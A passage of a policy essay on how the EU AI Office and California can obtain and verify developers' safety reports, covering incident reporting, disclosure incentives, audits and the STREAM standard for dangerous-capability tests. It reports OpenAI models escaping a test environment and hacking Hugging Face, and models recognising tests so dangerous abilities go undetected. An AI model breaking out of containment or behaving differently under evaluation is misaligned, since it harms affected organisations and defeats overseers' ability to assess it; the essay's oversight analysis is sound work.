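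One way to combine the two is to standardise the questions and leave the answers open. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, observes that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For example, two developers might both report that their models cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, one after a week of testing and the other after three months. With such a taxonomy, the AI Office could see this difference, though it would still have to decide whether a week was enough.

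For most documents, a short common core plus an open section for anything specific to the model would probably work better than either alone. The core needs to stay short because developers are likely to write filler under headings that don't apply to them. Developers should also have to explain any field they leave blank.

### Speed and accuracy

In the first days after an incident, a developer may not know what went wrong. If it reports immediately, some of the report may be false. If it waits for a full investigation, the same fault may harm other people in the meantime. California gives developers five times as long to report as New York does.

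Whether a regulator should act on an early report or wait for a more accurate one depends largely on whether the harm is still spreading. Suppose each day without an effective warning causes a loss of 1. A report on day 2 identifies the right cause 70 per cent of the time, and acting on the wrong cause adds a loss of 5. The true cause becomes known on day 15. If the harm is still spreading, acting on the early report leads to an average loss of (0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × 20) = 7.4, while waiting leads to a loss of 15. If the harm has already stopped, acting early leads to an average loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, while waiting leads to none, so the regulator should wait.

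The Code handles the conflict between speed and accuracy by requiring incident reports in stages. A rough first report lets officials warn others, and the later root cause analysis gives them a better basis for changing a rule. Staging works only if developers mark which facts are provisional and correct them later. The threat of a fine for negligently giving the AI Office incorrect information could discourage developers from providing provisional facts, since a vague answer to a formal request may seem safer than a precise one that turns out to be wrong. The AI Office could reduce this problem by publicly committing not to punish errors in information that a developer labelled as uncertain and corrected promptly.

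Deadlines apply only if the law covers the event. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a New York Times analysis relayed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, it was unclear whether the AI Act covered the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Four months later, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU.

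### What different readers want

How to settle these conflicts depends on who will read the document. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) compared what three groups want to know about generative AI. The preregistered study surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026, of whom 250 used AI tools, 94 built AI models or products and 56 worked or advised on AI policy. Participants rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations, privacy information and independent audits, and said whether an AI tool they used offered each one. The researchers also held a focus group with 20 of the users.

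Users, policymakers and builders wanted much the same things. Each group's average rating for the importance of the features was between 82 and 84 out of 100, and accuracy and privacy mattered most to all three. They differed much more over what they thought they were getting. Among people who gave a definite answer, users reported that 47 per cent of the features were available, compared with 60 per cent for policymakers and 65 per cent for builders. Of users, 28 per cent thought current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49 per cent of policymakers and 53 per cent of builders.

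Part of the difference seems to come from how easy the information is to find and understand. Only 29 per cent of users had heard of or used system cards, compared with 68 per cent of policymakers and 73 per cent of builders. Users who knew about the cards rated them less useful than builders did. 80 per cent of builders but 66 per cent of users said their AI tool provided privacy information, perhaps because builders know which settings and policies to look at.

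People's priorities also changed with the task. When users considered a low-stakes question, 12 per cent named limits on the system's use among the three most useful features. For a question about health, 44 per cent did. The share of builders who picked at least one governance feature, such as audits or training data, rose from 56 to 77 per cent when they had to choose between models. Few people chose a "nutrition label" in any scenario, including just 6 per cent of users asking about health, which is a poor sign for proposals to serve the public mainly with short standard labels.

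Smith and colleagues conclude that no single standard can serve everyone, and they warn against using their results to justify less documentation. Their evidence supports a more modest conclusion at least as well. Since the groups want similar things, developers could draw on one full set of facts and present it differently to each. A user needs a clear statement of a model's limits while using it, even if it is incomplete. A company choosing between models needs comparable results, and an official investigating one model needs the details that make it unusual.

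The survey is weaker evidence about regulators. Smith and colleagues recruited the policymakers mainly through personal networks and asked them to imagine judging a chatbot's answer, not making a regulatory decision. For some features, many participants could not say whether the information was available, including 121 who did not know whether it was available for independent audits. The study also measures what people want, which may differ from what would improve their decisions. Experts can have this problem too. In an earlier study that Smith and colleagues cite, data scientists placed too much trust in charts meant to explain a model's behaviour.

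### Whether to demand training data yet

A disclosure can also fail because nobody knows how to interpret it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason not to demand pretraining data yet. Pretraining data are the data a developer first trains a model on, before adapting it to particular tasks.

Raman and colleagues are concerned with fairness between social groups. Researchers do not understand well how biases in pretraining data carry over into the products that companies later build, so a regulator who received the data could not tell which products would treat people unfairly. The regulator would also need to know how the data will be used to judge them. For example, a developer that removes racist language from a model might leave it unable to find the clauses in old US property deeds that barred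 people of certain races from owning or occupying homes. Developers often regard the data as proprietary, and broad demands for disclosure could burden smaller companies most. For now, Raman and colleagues prefer disclosures that people can act on, such as which companies use a model and for what purposes, but they accept that later research may justify asking for more.

This is a good argument against asking the AI Office to judge fairness by reading datasets. As a general argument against access to training data, it has three weaknesses. The first is that many uses of the data require no theory of bias. The novelist looking for her books needs only a way to search the data. An evaluator can check the data for test questions, because a model trained on them may score well from memory.

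Methods of interpretation are also unlikely to improve quickly if only developers can study the data. Raman and colleagues partly accept this, saying that developers who cannot afford to research how their choices affect fairness should disclose enough for outsiders to do so. But a wealthy developer that does the research and keeps the results to itself leaves outsiders just as uninformed. In the paper's example from medicine, models that detect skin cancer are less accurate on darker skin, and researchers with access to the training sets could trace this to the fact that most patients in them had lighter skin. General-purpose models are harder to study because they have no single use, but that also makes outside research more necessary.

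If a developer deletes its data or fails to record it, there may be nothing left to study once better methods exist. That is a strong reason to keep the data, even if there is no strong case for handing it over. A reasonable rule for now would require developers to preserve the data or a detailed record of it, answer searches for particular works, and give qualified researchers access on terms that protect trade secrets.

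### The cost of writing reports

Every requirement takes up the time of people who could be doing something else. *Key opportunities for improvement*, the unsigned paper on the second draft of the Code, makes this complaint most directly. The draft would have required developers to assess every six months whether they were following their safety frameworks and whether the frameworks were adequate. The paper says this would divert safety engineers and researchers into producing "redundant documentation". A similar unsigned paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, says that parts of that draft would use up limited resources for managing risk without clearly adding value.

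Trade associations made broader versions of the complaint under their own names. In *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the German industry federation BDI called the draft's reporting burdens highly demanding and costly. Twelve European digital associations still found the third draft too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. In *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), the German digital association Bitkom welcomed the final Code, which the Commission presented in July 2025, as simpler than the first drafts but still warned of heavy bureaucracy.

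These organisations represent companies that would have to pay for compliance, and their statements do not estimate how many hours of safety work the reports would displace. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage judged the most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies. The final Code also partly addressed the complaint by making framework reviews yearly and waiving Model Report updates when nothing relevant has changed.

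The complaint still deserves some weight, because the people who can explain a dangerous result are often the ones who could fix it, and reporting takes up their time. Reporting takes much less work when a developer can reuse documents it needs anyway, as California allows with system cards. An update that listed only what had changed since the last report would save time for both the developer and the regulator.

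### The regulator's capacity to read

The AI Office has few people to read what it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the Office's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to an earlier parliamentary answer, the whole office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*).

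McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that at the end of July the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Yet Uuk notes that the New York Times put the AI safety unit at only about 40 people in late September. The new staff may have joined other units or not yet started, or the reports may have counted some of the same people twice.

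Outside estimates of what the office needs are much higher. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Transformer also puts the office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with.

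Whether 40 people are enough depends on how closely they read each report. If fifteen companies each have two models under the strictest rules and report on each model twice a year, they produce 60 Model Reports a year. If one official spends a week on each report, the work takes fewer than two full-time staff. If a proper check takes three people four weeks, it takes 720 weeks of work a year, or about 16 full-time staff at 44 working weeks each. That is almost half of a 36-person unit, not counting the staff needed to run evaluations, read safety frameworks and follow up incidents.

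The AI Office is also receiving other documents. Its first requests for information included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, and it has opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler. With its present staff, it can probably skim everything but check only a small part in depth. Reports would therefore help it most if they made it easy to choose what to check, by putting changes and unfavourable results first and the full evidence after them.

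## Whether a developer's own account can be relied on

The AI Office can check only a small part of what developers send it, so it has to take the rest on trust. The risk depends largely on whether developers have reasons to tell the truth when nobody is checking.

### The unravelling argument

Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, separately showed that sellers may reveal what they know about their goods even if no law requires it. In their models, sellers can stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check what they say. Buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding something, which pushes sellers to speak up. Economists call this result "unravelling".

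In a simplified market, each developer's model has a safety score from 0 to 10, all scores are equally common, and customers pay more for models they believe to be safer. If every developer keeps its score secret, customers assume that each model scores the average, 5. Developers with scores above 5 then gain by publishing. Once they have all published, the silent developers average 2.5, so those between 2.5 and 5 gain by publishing too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

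The argument assumes that customers can check a published score, that they know the developer has a score, that they draw the right conclusion when the developer doesn't publish it, and that publishing costs nothing. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

| What changes | Which developers stay silent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only those with a score of 0 |
| Publishing costs the equivalent of 1 point | Those below 2 |
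| Half of customers assume that a silent developer is average | Those below 3.3 |
| Half of developers have no score to publish | Those with no score, and those with a score below 4.1 |
| Nobody can check a score | Silence no longer matters, because anyone can claim a 10 |

If publishing a score reduces its benefit to the developer by 1 point, a developer with a score of 2 does equally well by publishing or staying silent. Publishing nets it 1, and customers assume a score of 1 for silent developers, whose scores lie between 0 and 2. When half of developers have no score, those with poor scores can stay silent without revealing their results, because customers cannot tell them from companies that never ran the tests. Customers should ignore scores that nobody can check, just as a regulator should ignore reports it knows to be slanted.

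The premise that outsiders can check a claim is the weakest one for AI. Many properties of the most advanced models are hard to verify directly even for their own developers, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Training data are one example. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and that questioning a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. An examiner can partly test whether a developer used the data it lists by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to those texts and to texts it was not trained on. Checking the list for omissions, which are usually what a suspicious reader cares about most, is much harder because the examiner has to guess what might be missing.

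Most chatbot users will not notice when a system card lacks a test result, because they have never heard of system cards. AI Office officials working from a template will notice, although they may not know whether the developer ran the test.

Penalties can make a claim credible even if nobody checks it, but only if they are large compared with what a company gains by lying. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the large developers the law covers, and a company pays only if it is caught.

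### Two records of self-reporting

The best direct evidence on companies' accounts of their own AI systems comes from local government in the United States. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the "FactSheet", a form of 23 open-ended questions that public bodies put to companies selling them AI. The questions cover what the system does, its data, and how the vendor tested and manages it. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations, created the form. The researchers reviewed 39 completed forms, interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and spent months observing the coalition's work.

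The forms often lacked the detail about design, testing and governance that agencies needed to make a decision. Agencies wanted to use the forms to assess risks before buying, while vendors often treated them as marketing or a low-risk obligation. Vendors worried about legal liability, competitors and how agencies would interpret their answers, and they gained little by giving more detail.

The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms, which works as a kind of marketplace. But its reviewers mainly check whether a form is complete, and leave each agency to judge whether the answers are accurate. Agencies vary widely in their ability to do this. A vendor can therefore avoid a suspicious blank by writing something vague, which is harder to interpret than no answer. This undermines the unravelling argument, which predicts that vendors with good test results will publish them and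 agencies will grow wary of the rest.

The researchers read forms and interviewed people but did not test the products, so the study is evidence of missing detail, not of false statements. All the vendors they interviewed had 200 employees or fewer. A large developer's confidential Model Reports may well be better, because the developer has less to fear from competitors and faces greater legal risk for a poor report.

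Food labels have a much longer record. Campaigners often call for "nutrition facts" for AI, but Shen and colleagues respond that nutrition labels are themselves hard to enforce. They argue the food industry shows that a disclosure rule works only if the regulator has the power and resources to enforce it and companies have reasons to comply.

A US nutrition label is the food company's own account. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve it in advance, and allows a food to contain up to 20 per cent more calories than its label states. Urban, Dallal and colleagues (2010) measured the calories in diet foods for *The Accuracy of Stated Energy Contents of Reduced-Energy, Commercially Prepared Foods*. Ten frozen supermarket meals had on average 8 per cent more calories than their labels stated, and 29 restaurant dishes had on average 18 per cent more than the restaurants stated.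 The sample was small, but on average both kinds of seller understated calories, which suited them. In *Food Labeling* (2008), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had little assurance that companies were obeying the labelling laws, because its oversight had not kept up with the growing number of food companies.

The packaged-food figures are fairly encouraging evidence for self-reports, since most shoppers can ignore an error of 8 per cent, but claims about food are unusually easy to check. Anyone can buy a frozen meal and have a laboratory measure its calories, and everyone agrees on what a calorie is. There is no agreed unit for measuring whether a model's safeguards are "robust", and an outsider may need weeks of privileged access to test them.

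### The EU's first requests for information

The AI Office began asking formal questions on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but did not name the companies. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing the models, how much access outside evaluators get, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. She said the Commission did not write to some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

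The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. The AI Office treated silence as a reason for suspicion, as a competent reader would under the unravelling argument. Yet silence had been common until then. Euractiv had reported earlier that many developers had published only cursory information about their training data and that some had published none.

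OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. On 9 October the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on the loss of control of models the same day, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

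Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) followed on 14 October. Constantin (2026) summarised it for The Next Web in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writing that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Next Web had not independently verified this, and the claim comes from press reports rather than a published decision, so outsiders cannot tell what was wrong with the documents. "Insufficient" could mean that they were vague, left out important facts or lacked supporting evidence, not necessarily that they were false.

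In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk relays a report by the news site Rapporteur that the new questions covered the number of incidents, where in the EU they had an effect, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

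The number of incidents is a basic fact, and if the Commission still lacked it in November, the companies' earlier accounts were seriously incomplete. A more charitable explanation is that officials already had a figure and wanted it in a formal reply, because a developer can be fined for answering a formal request falsely. In either case, the AI Office did not think it could rely on what the two companies had volunteered.

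### What each kind of check can establish

Follow-up questions are the easiest way to check a developer's account. They can turn a vague claim into a precise one, which an official can compare with other evidence, but they cannot produce facts the developer does not have. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* reports that OpenAI realised only five days later that one of its tests was responsible. If a regulator had asked OpenAI about incidents during those five days, the company could honestly have answered that it knew of none.

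The regulator can also test the model itself, which removes most of the need to trust the developer. The Commission's rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026. They let developers comment on preliminary findings and see the file in proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A single clear demonstration can prove that a model has a dangerous ability or that a safeguard fails. Proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because a more skilful tester might succeed where the first one failed. Tests of a model also cannot establish much about the company's past conduct, such as whether managers ignored a warning before release.

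An independent audit is better suited to questions about a company's conduct. Auditors can read internal records, interview staff and publish a conclusion without revealing trade secrets. They can establish whether the company followed its safety framework, but to judge whether the framework was good enough, they need a standard other than the company's own promises.

The reliability of an audit also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked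 some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Even so, it is a strong warning against letting AI developers choose and pay their auditors with nobody checking the results.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a regulator would never think to ask about, such as an alarming test result that managers cut from a Model Report. The AI Office has a reporting tool for them, and California's *SB 53* exempts their reports from the state's public records law. But an employee may see only part of what happened or misunderstand it, and a regulator cannot choose which companies will have an employee willing to come forward. The absence of complaints is therefore not evidence that a company's reports are accurate.

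Penalties for false statements can affect what a developer writes, although they don't uncover false statements by themselves. A false statement is profitable if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a developer with annual turnover of €10 billion could gain €5 million by exaggerating its safeguards. The maximum EU fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or €300 million, so the lie would be unprofitable if the chance of getting caught exceeded 1 in 60. Under California's cap of $1 million per violation, a lie worth $5 million would be profitable even if the state were certain to discover it.

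This calculation leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which could cost a company far more than the fine. It also assumes that regulators impose the maximum, which they may not. Still, California chose a weak penalty. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximum would have been $100 million.

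### California's "trust but verify"

California's law is the clearest attempt to combine self-reporting with outside checks. Its motto comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "an ethos of 'trust but verify'". *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind this approach and how to put it into practice.

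Singer and colleagues start from an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait, the public may suffer serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies to design their own ways of managing risk, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind their choices. Public bodies are then supposed to verify these disclosures.

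SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the law does not specify standards or methods for safety frameworks, but a company must follow whatever framework it publishes. If the company changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The duty to follow the framework makes its promises enforceable, but also gives developers a reason to promise little. A commitment to "appropriate testing", for example, is much harder to break than a commitment to test each model for three months. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them.

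Checking whether companies keep even their own promises is difficult. A July 2025 California State Assembly analysis of the bill described a version that required annual third-party audits, but the final law does not require them.

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but they conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and companies, must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much will depend on early decisions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports officials should look at first. Some contributors now work for organisations with a stake in these decisions, including one at Anthropic and another at the state office that receives the incident reports.

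California has since passed two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to be audited. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that it was audited is relevant but not conclusive. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to join a state register from 2029 and meet independence standards.

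On 18 November 2026, eight days after the Carnegie report, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* presented recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. This would address the main weakness of auditing under SB 53, because auditors could compare a company's conduct with a standard the company did not write. These are only recommendations so far, and developers still write the frameworks that bind them.

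### When an unchecked account is good enough

A regulator can reasonably accept a developer's word in several situations. Checking a developer's report takes people away from other work, and the effort is wasted if the report would not have changed any decision.

A developer's account is easiest to believe when it admits something that hurts the developer, since companies rarely gain by inventing their own failures. When OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, readers had little reason to doubt that the breach had happened, but more reason to doubt any reassurance that came with the admission, such as a claim that the damage was limited.

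A regulator can also rely on many unchecked statements if it checks a few at random and punishes falsehoods severely. Suppose a developer could gain €5 million from a lie and faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If the AI Office checks one claim in twenty and its checks always detect false claims, the expected fine for lying is €15 million, which is more than the developer would gain. If the checks detect only one false claim in five, the expected fine falls to €3 million and lying becomes profitable. Random checks therefore save a lot of work when a thorough check can reliably tell whether a claim is true, but much less when even a thorough check could easily miss a false one.

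A thorough check can settle some important claims. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. They complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. These two kinds of claims are promising places to start, because training runs and tests leave records that an inspector can compare with the developer's report.

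A third reason to accept imperfect self-reports is that they can lead to better ones. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the FactSheets worked poorly as assessments but could help vendors and agencies start a conversation and build trust, which may encourage fuller disclosure later. The study did not measure this effect. The effect also depends on agencies being able to ask further questions and refuse to buy. The AI Office has comparable leverage over developers, but a member of the public reading a system card has none.

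None of this helps with reassuring claims that nobody can check. A developer may sincerely say that its model has no dangerous abilities beyond those its own tests found, but a regulator should make the same decision as if the developer had said nothing.

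## Use in scientific review

A reassuring claim becomes more useful if the developer explains it well enough for an expert to look for its weak points. In the EU, that expert might be an evaluator at the AI Office or a member of the Scientific Panel. As in peer review, the expert reconstructs the developer's argument, checks the method behind each step, and decides whether the result supports the conclusion.

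Suppose a developer concludes that its new model cannot meaningfully help a beginner make a biological weapon, and cites a low score on a virology test. This conclusion depends on assumptions the developer may not have written down. The test has to measure something a beginner would need. The tested model has to be about as capable as the released one, and the testers have to have tried as hard as a determined criminal would. The score also has to be low compared with a baseline, such as a trained virologist's score. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a dangerous model could have produced the same score.

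If a report omits the model version, for example, a reviewer can conclude that the result does not yet support the claim, without having to show that the model is dangerous. The AI Office can then ask for the missing information or run its own test.

### What a report on one test has to contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a reviewer needs to know about a test of a dangerous ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons, but they expect it would be easy to extend to areas such as hacking.

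The report should first describe who might misuse the model, what they would be trying to do, and which of the model's abilities would help them. In a sample text, McCaslin and colleagues describe a small group of beginners with about $15,000 who want to make a dangerous pathogen and whose main obstacle is laboratory technique. A test of troubleshooting experiments is relevant to that threat, but a test of textbook biology may not be.

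The reviewer also needs to know how many questions there were, who wrote the answers, how the testers graded the responses, and what a typical question looked like. The format can affect the result. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test that asked for one correct answer from several. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) note in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the test's designers later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to pick every correct answer. o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 35 per cent, so the easier format may have hidden a real improvement.

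A model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly even if it knows the answers, and a criminal who gets past its safeguards may be able to use all of that knowledge. The report should therefore identify the exact version tested, its active safeguards, any attempts to bypass them, and how often the model refused. Testing only a version without safeguards can also underestimate what the model can do. On two tests, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the extra training used to stop refusals can damage a model's other abilities. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both versions.

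Testers can often raise a model's score through elicitation, which includes rewriting the prompts, giving the model tools such as web search, or letting it try several times. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single elicitation techniques improved scores enough to rival those of much larger models. A low score after a day of simple prompting is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. The reviewer needs a list of the techniques, the limits on time and computing power, and some measure of the effort, such as staff hours.

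A model's test score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, and found it somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The humans had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison makes the model look better relative to them than it is. The human scores need the same scrutiny as the model's. If the experts were rushed or had no reason to try hard, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

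The report should also give the uncertainty in the score and how many times the testers ran the test. One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 had 33 questions about biological weapons. With so few questions, a score near 50 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, assuming the questions are a random sample of those the testers might have asked. Repeating the test evens out random variation in the model's answers, but it cannot make up for too few questions.

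The reviewer needs to know what result would have changed the developer's decision. Otherwise a developer could run the test, see the score and choose a threshold just above it. McCaslin and colleagues give full credit only if the report also discloses whether the developer registered its interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends publicly registering the hypotheses, methods and decision rules before a test, and recording the score the testers expect.

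The STREAM checklist does not cover one newer problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A developer's report should now also describe any signs that the model recognised the test, and how the testers looked for them.

### An invented result, reported in two ways

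A developer might report a test in one sentence:

> The model scored 52 per cent on our virology test, below our threshold for concern.

A reviewer can do little with this except accept it or repeat the work. The same developer could have written:

> We tested whether the model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree correct mistakes in virology experiments. It answered 200 short-answer questions written by four virologists. We used the release version with its safeguards removed, and it refused no questions. Two engineers spent three weeks improving the prompts and tools. The model scored 38 per cent after the first week, 46 after the second and 52 after the third (95 per cent confidence interval: 45 to 59). Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 55 per cent on the same test, with eight hours and internet access. Before testing, we told the UK AI Security Institute that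 we would delay the release if the model scored 55 per cent or more.

The longer statement makes the developer's conclusion look weaker. The confidence interval runs past 55 per cent, so the model may be as good as the virologists. The score also rose by 6 points in the last week of work, and a fourth week might have taken it over the threshold. A reviewer should conclude that the test does not rule out the dangerous ability.

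She can also work out what evidence would be more convincing. The margin of error is 7 points, and it would have to be below 3 for a score of 52 to be clearly under the threshold. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, this would take about 1,100 questions instead of 200. The engineers would also need to keep working until they could no longer raise the score. If the model then scored 52 per cent, the claim would be much stronger, although twelve virologists are still a small group for estimating how well experts do.

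### How real reports score

The STREAM standard has 28 criteria. Three cover the threat, nine cover how the test is built and graded, three cover the model version and elicitation, three cover the results, five cover the comparison with humans or another baseline, and five cover the interpretation. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. The information must be in the report itself, because a reviewer who has to search other papers for details such as human scores may miss them. Developers can withhold hazardous details without losing points if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, that vouches for them in the report.

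STREAM measures how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could earn full marks for carefully describing a bad test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

Reed and colleagues applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two analysts graded each test independently and settled their differences with the third analyst. The team also sent the results to the companies for comment. The number of applicable criteria varies because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

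| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The developers could have improved their reports a good deal by copying one another. For versions of the same virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report.

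No report met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, described the elicitation in full, or stated what specifically would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not make clear how the results would combine to determine the risk level. These gaps matter more than the totals suggest, because a reviewer who does not know how hard the testers tried, or what result would have worried them, cannot tell whether a model's low score supports the conclusion, even if the report meets every other criterion.

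Developers may have omitted these details because a published question might help an attacker or end up in a later model's training data, and because elicitation methods can be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest redacting the most sensitive parts of an example and letting an independent body check the elicitation. They accept that developers may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule, but still want developers to register in advance the kinds of results that would raise their estimate of the risk.

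The study is small, and all three of its authors also helped write STREAM. They chose companies that were already among the most open, so the average report in 2025 was probably worse. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so the scores are a poor guide to the system cards of late 2026.

The AI Office should be better placed than these reviewers were, because it receives Model Reports almost unredacted and they include random samples rather than just the single example STREAM requires. But nobody outside the Office can grade the reports to check whether developers comply with the Code.

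### The judgments behind a safety claim

Even a complete account of a test leaves some of the developer's decisions unexplained. Each signatory to the *Code of Practice* sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and then decides whether its model meets them. Martino Lena argues that many such decisions are value judgments that look like technical necessities, and that regulators cannot challenge these judgments without recognising them as such.

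Her first example is from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model was capable but unwilling. This is cautious because it risks overstating the model's abilities rather than missing a dangerous one. Another developer could count refusals as failures and get a very different result.

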